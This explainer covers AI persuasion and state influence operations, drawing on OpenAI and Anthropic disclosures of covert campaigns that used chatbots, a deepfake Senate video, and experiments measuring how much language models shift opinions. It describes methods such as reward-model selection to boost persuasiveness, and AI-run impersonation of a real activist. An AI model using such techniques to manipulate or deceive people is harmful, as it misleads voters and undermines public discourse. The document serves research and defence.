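# Unequal access to AI persuasion: state influence operations, citizens and campaigns

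## When would rival persuasion campaigns cancel out?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or how they vote. It mostly involves large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A campaign can use a model to write posts and adverts, run accounts that pass for real people, or argue one to one with a voter for as long as the voter is willing. Parties and candidates can do this openly. Governments and hired firms can also do it through influence operations, which are organised attempts to shift opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind them.

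The effect of a persuasion campaign depends on its reach and its persuasiveness. Reach is the number of real people who see or hear a message. Persuasiveness is the average change in attitude among the people who receive it, measured in percentage points against a control group of similar people who did not. A campaign needs both to have an effect, so a slogan that a whole country sees may still change no one's attitude.

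In December 2025 MIT Technology Review reported on experiments in which people chatted with politically biased AI models. Political Wire's *Chatbots More Effective at Swaying Voters Than Ads* (2025) reprinted the main finding, that a chat with such a model did more than political advertisements to nudge both Democrats and Republicans towards the other party's presidential candidate. The political scientist Alexander Coppock asked whether everyone's chatbots would then persuade us "to a draw". Andrew Guess, also a political scientist, replied that uneven access to the technology and uneven use of it could prevent that.

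The experiments give Coppock's question some force because the chatbots worked for either party. If they had worked for only one, rival campaigns could not have cancelled out. It is less clear how far the result applies to a real election, because the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out.

### What a draw requires

Rival campaigns cancel out when they move people by equal amounts in opposite directions, leaving almost no net change. Many voters may still change their minds, for example if 10,000 switch to each side.

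Rival persuasion campaigns would cancel out only if several conditions happened to coincide. Both sides would have to run campaigns, and those campaigns would have to push for opposite outcomes. Their messages would also have to be about equally persuasive and reach the same people at about the same time.

Rival campaigns cannot cancel out when only one side is campaigning, which is often the case. Suppose a foreign government promotes its position on a port concession that most citizens have never thought about. No opposing campaign exists, and organising one would take money and weeks. Secrecy makes the problem worse. A candidate can answer a rival's advert the next day, but cannot answer a foreign ministry without knowing that it runs the forty friendly-looking accounts spreading its message.

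Even when both sides run campaigns, one may have the better model. In a *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the gain in persuasion at about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's computing power. One side may also be less scrupulous. In the research that Political Wire excerpted, the most persuasive models also made the most false claims. This correlation doesn't establish that the falsehoods persuaded people, but a campaign that never checks its facts still has one fewer constraint than one that does.

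Money most directly affects reach, because campaigns have to pay for advertising space, staff and convincing accounts. But a big budget doesn't always buy a big audience. Most of the state operations that AI companies have exposed so far reached few real people.

Two campaigns that win the same number of votes can also fail to cancel out if they win them in different places. If one wins 10,000 votes in a marginal state and the other wins 10,000 in a state it was going to carry anyway, the net effect on the national vote is zero, but the election result may have changed. Campaigns can also fail to cancel out because of timing, since opponents have no time to answer a message released the night before the vote, however well funded they are.

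The last requirement, that the campaigns have opposite aims, is easy to overlook when picturing two candidates competing for votes. Some operations do not try to win anyone over. If a state buries its critics in abuse until they stop posting, a second campaign that does the same to the state's supporters silences more people without bringing the critics back. Similarly, if a state wants people to give up on knowing what is true, an opposing flood of dubious claims adds to the confusion. Whether campaigns cancel out also depends on which outcome is measured. If two rival campaigns each persuade 10,000 of the other's supporters to stay at home, the margin between the candidates is unchanged, but 20,000 people have not voted. Two dishonest campaigns can also cancel out in votes and still leave the public believing more false things than before.

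### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how money, reach and persuasiveness combine. Two campaigns target the same 1,000,000 people. One has $1,000,000 to spend and the other has $100,000. Reaching one person once costs $1, and each campaign wins over 1% of the people it reaches.

The richer campaign reaches all one million people and gains 10,000 votes. The poorer campaign reaches 100,000 of them and gains 1,000 votes, which leaves a gap of 9,000. The campaigns cancel out among the 100,000 people who hear from both, because each wins 1,000 votes there. The whole gap comes from the 900,000 people who hear only from the richer campaign.

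If AI then makes both campaigns twice as persuasive, each side wins over 2% of the people it reaches, the totals become 20,000 and 2,000, and the gap doubles to 18,000. The gap grows even though both campaigns have the same model and get the same improvement from it, because the richer one reaches ten times as many people. Equal access to the technology is therefore not enough to make the campaigns cancel out.

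A fall in cost can have the opposite effect. If AI leaves persuasiveness at 1% but cuts the price of a contact to $0.10, the poorer campaign can afford 1,000,000 contacts, enough to reach everybody once. The richer campaign can afford 10,000,000, or ten for each person. The effect on the gap depends on how well repeat contacts work. If only the first contact with each person wins votes, both sides gain 10,000 votes and the gap disappears. If every contact works as well as the first, the richer side gains 100,000 votes and the poorer side 10,000, a gap ten times as large as before the price fell.

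| Cost of a contact | Effect of a contact | Richer side gains | Poorer side gains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1% won over | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| $1 | 2% won over | 20,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| $0.10 | 1%, only the first contact counts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| $0.10 | 1%, each repeat worth half the one before | about 19,980 | 10,000 | about 9,980 |
| $0.10 | 1%, every contact counts in full | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |

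In the fourth row, the gap is, perhaps surprisingly, still slightly larger than the original 9,000, even though repetition wears off fast, with the second message having half the effect of the first and the third a quarter. Cheap contacts narrow the gap only if the richer side's nine extra contacts together add less than nine-tenths of what its first one did.

Even the case with no gap depends on the richer campaign running out of new people to reach. With an audience of 10,000,000, it would spend its money on new people instead of reaching the same people again, and would gain 100,000 votes to the poorer side's 10,000. In the original audience of 1,000,000, a sensible rich campaign would stop after the first $100,000 and have $900,000 left for a better model, better data about voters or a different election.

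### What political scientists found before AI

Public opinion researchers have long studied audiences like the 900,000 people who hear from only one side. Zaller (1992), in *Two-sided information flows*, separated one-sided flows of political messages from two-sided ones, in which a dominant message pushes much of the public one way and a less intense "countervalent" message partly counteracts it. His example of a nearly one-sided flow was the Iran–Contra affair, the scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran that hurt President Reagan's approval ratings. Even then, some Republican senators defended the president, and their remarks may have prevented worse damage. A weak reply can therefore reduce the effect of a strong message without coming close to cancelling it.

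This rests on Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model. People who follow politics more closely receive more political messages. People accept or reject these messages depending on their values and how much they know. When a pollster asks for an opinion, they answer from whichever accepted considerations come to mind. If a person holds L considerations on the liberal side and C on the conservative side, the chance of a liberal answer is L / (L + C).

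Under the formula, two equally matched campaigns can still change a person's answers, and the effect depends on the person. Suppose someone has eight liberal considerations and two conservative ones, and so gives a liberal answer 80% of the time. If each campaign adds five considerations and the person accepts them all, the chance of a liberal answer falls to 13 in 20, or 65%. This moves the person towards the middle and hurts the side that started ahead. A committed liberal who rejected the five conservative messages would instead become more likely to give a liberal answer.

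An intense message reaches even people who barely follow politics, while a fainter one tends to reach only those who do. The weaker side's reply may therefore miss the people least equipped to resist the stronger side. In a test of the two-message model using surveys from the Vietnam War, the changing balance of the opposing messages, together with differences in people's attention and values, accounted for both who held which view and how views changed from one survey to the next.

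Twenty years later, Zaller (2012) defended the core of the model in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, but thought the original book had made the public look too easy to lead. Leaders could not easily shape some opinions, such as hatred of taxes or fear of communism. Zaller also discussed the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. A change of one percentage point in attitudes in an AI experiment may therefore change votes by much less than a percentage point, for either side.

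In experiments published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested whether the stronger argument or the more often repeated one prevails when people hear both. They studied frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that emphasize one consideration over others. For instance, a rally by an extremist group can be presented as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Chong and Druckman showed adults and college students different mixtures of frames about such a rally and about a plan to manage urban growth. They varied how strong the frames were, how often people saw them and whether an opposing frame was present. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people saw it. Competition between frames changed the effect of framing but did not eliminate it.

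This is fairly good news for a small campaign, since money buys repetition more easily than it buys a good argument. It also gives some support to the version of the worked example in which extra contacts add little. But in a two-sided experiment the researchers make sure that everybody sees both frames, while a poor campaign can't count on being heard at all.

Evidence on unequal volume outside the laboratory comes from American television. In a study published in 2022, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw matched election returns from 2000 to 2018 with records of political adverts in more than 4,500 races, from the presidency down to state treasurer. For each county, they counted how many more adverts one party aired than the other in the last 64 days of the campaign. Campaigns may advertise most where they already expect to do well, which would make adverts look more effective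 than they are. The researchers therefore compared neighbouring counties in the same state that lay on opposite sides of a television market's border, and so saw different amounts of advertising for much the same race. They also tested whether future advertising appeared to affect present results, and found that it did not.

An advantage in adverts did move votes, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the office. A lead of 100 airings added about 0.02 percentage points to a candidate's share of the two-party vote in a presidential election, 0.04 to 0.06 in a Senate race, 0.08 to 0.09 in a House race and about 0.35 in a race for state treasurer. Going from a very large deficit to an equally large lead (a change of six standard deviations) shifted the result by about half a percentage point in a presidential race and about one and a half in a treasurer's race. The effects were probably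 larger for lesser offices because voters know so little about the candidates. In one set of surveys, nearly half the respondents could not place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. The adverts seem to have worked mainly by changing views of the candidates, and there was little sign that they changed which party's supporters turned out.

The researchers estimate that each extra vote costs about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a governor's race. The worked example's starting figure of $100 a vote is low but not wildly off. A $2 million advantage in a Senate race would bring in about 10,000 votes, enough to have decided several recent contests. Vavreck says in The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* that the effects "are small and go away quickly" but can still matter in a close race. Because the effects fade quickly, timing matters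 more. An early lead in advertising may be worth little by election day, and a late one gives the opponent no time to reply.

The study also provides inconclusive evidence on whether repeated contacts add up. The returns to extra advertising fell off only at very high volumes, which suggests that they do. But another airing reaches some new viewers as well as some who have seen the advert before, and a count of airings does not separate the two groups.

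In American television advertising, the average gap between the parties was close to zero for most offices below the presidency, and the two sides typically matched each other where advertising was heaviest. Advertising has been nearly even much of the time because both national parties, backed by donors and outside groups, could afford to keep up with each other. Their adverts were also public, so each side could see what it had to answer.

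## How far have state influence operations that use AI reached?

Unlike television adverts, covert operations are hard for an opponent to see. Since 2024, much of the public evidence on covert operations that use AI has come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies ban accounts they link to influence operations, publish some of the cases and usually rate each one on the Breakout Scale.

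### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed six categories in 2020 so that investigators could compare operations as they found them:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several social media platforms and reaches several communities.
4. It leaves social media because mainstream news outlets pick it up.
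5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The Breakout Scale's categories record where content appeared, which outsiders can check within days. Brookings published the scale, and its *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring whether the people targeted changed their behaviour. A rating therefore gives no indication of persuasiveness and little of reach. An article on a small regional news site can put an operation in category 4 even if the article has fewer readers than a popular post from a category 3 operation.

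### From spam to planted news stories

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) gave an early account of such cases, covering five operations that the company had disrupted in three months. Two were Russian: the previously unreported Bad Grammar, and Doppelganger. Bad Grammar's operators used the models to debug a Telegram bot and to write short political comments aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States. Doppelganger's operators used them to write comments in five European languages for X and the humour site 9GAG, translate articles for their own websites and turn news stories into Facebook posts.

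Spamouflage, a Chinese network, researched social media activity and wrote posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. The Iranian operation, the International Union of Virtual Media, produced and translated long articles for its own website. STOIC, a commercial company in Israel, ran the fifth operation, which OpenAI nicknamed Zero Zeno. It posted articles and comments on Instagram, Facebook and X. It also commented on the Indian elections, but OpenAI cut it off within a day.

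None of the five operations rated above category 2. Some of the networks used the models to write replies to their own posts, which made the posts look popular, but hardly any real people joined in. A few operators published the model's refusal messages by mistake. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reported a similar judgement from Meta, which said operators' use of AI had not weakened its ability to disrupt them.

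By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, some of which involved hacking. The case in OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) with the widest reach on social media was a hoax about AI use. In June, an X account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll whose ChatGPT credits had run out. Someone, probably in the United States, had written the message by hand. The original post got five reposts and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, which put the hoax near the top of category 3. All the election-related operations that year stayed in category 2.

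Stop News, a Russian operation described in the same update, also reached category 3, although most of its X accounts had fewer than 100 followers and its Facebook and Instagram accounts had 2,100 in total. It received the rating mainly because a few local organisations, including a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and a Californian business association, had agreed to "information partnerships" with its fake news sites.

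Later operations got further by placing articles with real news outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described the first time the company had seen a Chinese actor plant anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American media. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) placed two operations at the low end of category 4. One, partly run by a firm for hire, defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The other, from Russia, published commentary on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who does not seem to exist. Both did badly on social media, where the Argentine campaign's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions.

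OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their copy. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy was convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

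The rise from category 2 to category 4 is not clear evidence of a trend, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. It is consistent with one case in the February 2026 report. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts posted one each. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The tweets differed in wording, so this was not a controlled experiment, but OpenAI reasonably concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. A small campaign using the same model would still lack an account with that many followers.

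### China's "cyber special operations"

In the largest effort in the February 2026 report, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". These status reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, thousands of accounts and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user came back with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Few people saw the results. No video that OpenAI found on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views, and most of the posts drew no reaction.

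The unit's own figures were also poor. In one update, it counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or less than 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments. Officials reporting to their superiors usually have a reason to flatter the results, so the true figure is unlikely to be much better.

But many of these operations tried to silence particular critics. According to the status reports, operators spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, posed as American immigration officials to frighten another dissident, and filed thousands of complaints to get X to restrict the account of a third, Hui Bo. Voice of America had reported on the fake death notices in 2023. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account but could not confirm why. The reports also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely. Hui and the better-known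 dissident Li Ying ("Teacher Li") were still active on X at the end of November 2025.

OpenAI argued in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter on AI policy, that anyone who still measures China's operations by likes and retweets is "missing the point". It proposed looking at institutional capacity instead, meaning the staff, the provincial teams and the place of this work in routine policing. The criticism is sound, because a threat can work on its target without getting any likes. The proposed replacement is less convincing, because governments can waste money on hundreds of staff. A better test of intimidation is what the targets did next, such as whether they stopped posting or turned down an interview, but outsiders rarely have that information.

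OpenAI's June report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two much smaller efforts. In one, people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. In the other, accounts posted cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Connected accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI put the activity in category 1, with little or no engagement. OpenAI has a stake in the data centre debate, but it acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had.

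### Nine operations that used Claude

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes nine influence operations, the broadest recent set of cases. States or their media ran four of them. Two of the nine were influence-as-a-service, in which private firms sell influence operations to clients.

| Actor | Type of sponsor | Method of distribution | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
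| Russian-speaking operative in the Central African Republic | State (Russia) | FM radio, Telegram, local news outlets | 4 |
| Staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies | State (Iran) | Iranian messaging platforms, international social media | 3 |
| Operator working for Emirati officials | State (United Arab Emirates) | About 300 fake influencer accounts, a front organisation | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh | None found; content favoured the Awami League, an opposition party | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | 3 |
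| LKM Company, France | Unidentified clients | About 70 fake news sites and over 300 X accounts | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Turkey | Commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site | 2 |
| People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran | Opposition movement in exile | The movement's own television, radio and social media | 2 |
| One person in Kenya | Unidentified; content favoured the government | Posts on X | 1 |
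| Four users producing content for Russian state media | State media (Russia) | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Not rated |

Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no reaction from real people. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, with little visible response. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them. The platform's operators could also order artificial views, and one request was for a million, so the count may overstate the account's real audience.

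The widest authentic reach came through state media. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operative in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts and posts that read like the work of local journalists. Radio Lengo Songo broadcast the material every day, and Telegram channels and local news outlets repeated it. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, had found that the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. AI made the material easier to write, but Russia already had a radio station with listeners. Anthropic gives no audience figure, so the category 4 rating shows that the content was broadcast and reached the local press, but not how many people heard it.

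The four category 3 and 4 operations in the table also show that the ratings track audience size only loosely. One person in Bangladesh, who used Claude to mass-produce false stories for rural viewers, got the same category 3 as the Iranian and Emirati state operations. Anthropic gave all three that rating because their content appeared on several platforms. The Iranian operation also paid to spread its content through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, and the Emirati one had a funded network of about 300 accounts. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic could not identify all the channels that carried the videos and found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts where they appeared. The shared rating means that one person can spread content across as many platforms as a government office, but it does not measure how many people watched.

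### The fake Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar falsehood about Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in the previous election cycle.

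The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis and formerly directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, calls this a new method of distribution, because a chatbot presents the claim as an answer rather than as a stranger's post. The risk is greatest in the first hours, when there is no reliable article for the chatbot to draw on. Brandt adds that Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots. She also claims that they helped the story reach a much broader audience than a social media post could, but this is hard to assess without knowing how many people asked about Talarico that day.

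The video was part of a larger campaign. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) described manipulated videos of celebrities and posts that imitated real news outlets. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reported that videos against two Democratic Senate candidates misused the names and photographs of real people. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), Mark Warner and Jim Himes, two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, blamed Russia for the campaign.

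The vote took place on 3 November. Three weeks later, Open Measures' *After the Vote* reported that the results had heightened tensions within political communities but had not led to disruptive activity. That finding does not show whether the video lost Talarico any votes, and no public estimate of the video's effect seems to exist yet. Researchers could not estimate it from the election result, since many of the 850,000 views may have come from outside Texas or from people who had already made up their minds. They would have to compare similar Texans who did and did not come across the claim.

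### Does low engagement mean low effect?

Very low view counts show that content meant to win over the public persuaded almost no one, since a video with four views can have changed at most four minds. Engagement is a poorer guide, because many people read posts without reacting to them and listening to the radio produces no likes or comments. It is least informative about the Central African radio operation, which probably reached more real people than most of the other operations in Anthropic's report.

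The published cases also include only the operations that somebody caught. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) pointed out that some operations escape detection and that researchers see little of how people behave after they engage with the content. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI placed a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or build a website could be innocent or not. Careful operators are presumably harder to catch than careless ones, so the missing cases may include some of the most effective. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry, which may have made detection even harder before the midterms.

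This selection of cases could make such operations look either stronger or weaker than they are. Anthropic published the cases it considered most notable and novel, so the operations it caught but left out may have been weaker. But some of the published operations failed partly because the company stopped them. It banned LKM's account before the network could build a real audience, and nobody knows how the network would have done after another year.

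AI companies also can't see what happens to content once it leaves their systems. The Emirati operator used Claude to write testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, neither of whom was to mention the Emirates. Anthropic describes such testimony in one passage as delivered at a live session, but in another says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. A ban doesn't always end an operation either. In June 2024, OpenAI blocked a network that praised the government of Azerbaijan, and the network's known accounts then posted nothing through several European elections. Some resumed in August, with a few posts that seemed to come from another company's AI.

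Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its maker having a record of the use. The Chinese status reports mention tests of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on local machines. A government with its own computers and engineers can run these models more easily than a lone operator can, so the companies' reports may undercount operations by well-funded states especially. But the Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report were still using ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not say why.

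Finally, some operations need only a small audience. The Iranian exile group's operators had Claude imitate a real activist, based on about 8,400 of his Telegram posts. They also had it hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. A few dozen such conversations would score very low on the Breakout Scale, which mainly measures spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this objection and proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations with AI, an operation's place within a community and the information inside the models.

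None of this justifies assuming that the operations have large hidden effects. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* notes that intelligence agencies have a history of exaggerating the impact of their own operations for bureaucratic gain, which is easier because impact is hard to measure. The claim that Chinese dissidents gave up under pressure comes from status reports by officials with the same incentive, and OpenAI could confirm only some of what those reports describe.

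## Does a better model or a bigger budget buy more persuasion?

Most of the operations that AI companies have exposed reached too few people to show much about how well AI persuades those who pay attention. Experiments are better suited to that question because researchers pay participants to read a message or chat with a model. The results measure how persuasive the AI is, but not how many people it would reach.

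### What makes one model more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest such projects, tested the persuasiveness of 19 language models with 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

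Vargiu and Nai reported a gain of about 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computing power. That figure comes from these experiments and averages two different groups of models. Among models that the experimenters had all trained for conversation in the same way, the gain was 1.8 points. Among commercial models, size had no reliable effect. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), which are both probably much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, probably the same size as the March one, moved people by 8.6 points.

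The researchers attribute the gap between the two versions to post-training, which is further training of a finished model towards a particular goal. In a direct comparison, post-training added 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers also tried post-training models to persuade. The method that worked used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models but only 0.6 for commercial ones. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. Prompting a model to argue with facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

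Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, so the detailed voter files that rich campaigns buy would do little to make the conversation more persuasive. They may still help a campaign choose whom to talk to.

Because post-training has such a strong effect, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an actor with privileged access to the best techniques could gain a large advantage in shaping opinion, which would concentrate power. They also point out that the techniques need little computing power, so small actors could use them too. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the August 2024 GPT-4o.

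The second lesson needs qualification because the small model had help from a large commercial one, a version of GPT-4o that served as the reward model. Training the reward model also took 56,283 conversations with participants, which somebody has to pay for. Small campaigns would benefit most if someone else did that work and published the result.

A bigger model matters less when it only writes posts. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 720 messages from 24 models and found that each increase in size helped less than the one before. In the British experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But the evidence on conversations is mixed. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova,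 2026) reports research in which neither customised messages nor long conversations were more persuasive than a single basic argument.

Newer models now persuade people more than campaign adverts do. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, chatbots raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 points, against 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. These figures count people who ended up in favour, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive model on that issue, Claude Sonnet 4, raised support by 22.4 points and the least persuasive, Grok 4, by 18.8. Any campaign could pay to use either model, and the difference between them was much smaller than the effect of using a chatbot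 at all.

### AI against skilled people

A side without AI can still send people to argue its case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that tested how well this works, with 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy issues by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

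The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically each held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
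| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which may have been chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

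The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters.

The researchers attribute this to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for it, AI no longer had a clear advantage.

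Claim density is probably not the whole explanation. Coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was only equally persuasive, so the debaters seem to have persuaded more with each claim. The restriction also changed length, speed and content together, so the effect of the claims is hard to isolate. Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction to argue with information helped Claude and Grok slightly but cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7.

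In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same persuasive effect, and participants were bad at noticing when a partner made things up. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, and it made more false claims but became no more persuasive.

If the claim-density account is right, a side with only human persuaders probably can't close the gap in a text chat through training, because nobody can type 294 useful words in a second. Prepared material might help. The experiments disabled copying and pasting, so human persuaders had to write every reply from scratch, but a real campaign would not require this of its volunteers. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and all the conversations were in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not extend to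 persuaders people already know and trust. A volunteer on a neighbour's doorstep may therefore do better than the table suggests.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change people's behaviour as well as their opinions. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser. Donating part of a bonus is very different from changing a vote, but the result shows that AI's advantage isn't limited to survey answers.

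### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy issues rated their opinions a second time, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

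More of the effect survives over shorter periods. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. As with television adverts, this favours a campaign that can afford a late push, which here means many conversations close to the vote. Talking to the same people repeatedly would help even more if the effects add up, but Hackenburg and colleagues list that as a question for future research.

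### What a persuaded voter costs

All these participants were paid, whereas a campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to include the cost of finding them. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the version later published in the Journal of Experimental Political Science estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods.

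The chatbot estimates are based on three ways of recruiting people. One advert on Meta, which owns Facebook, invited users to chat without pay, and $199.74 bought 55 conversations. A second Meta advert offered users $1 for a conversation. The researchers also recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, at $2.39 a conversation. They assumed that each conversation had a lasting effect of five percentage points, so 20 conversations, which cost $48 on Prolific, would persuade one person.

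| Method | Cost per persuaded voter | What $1,000,000 would buy | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video adverts | $100 | 10,000 voters | 21,000 in a month |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $75 | 13,300 voters | No estimate |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $53 | 18,900 voters | 57,000 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $48 | 20,800 voters | 5,500 |

The third column is misleading because a campaign may run out of willing people before it runs out of money. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would cost around $263,000 and persuade 5,500 of them. The campaign could not spend the remaining $737,000 there.

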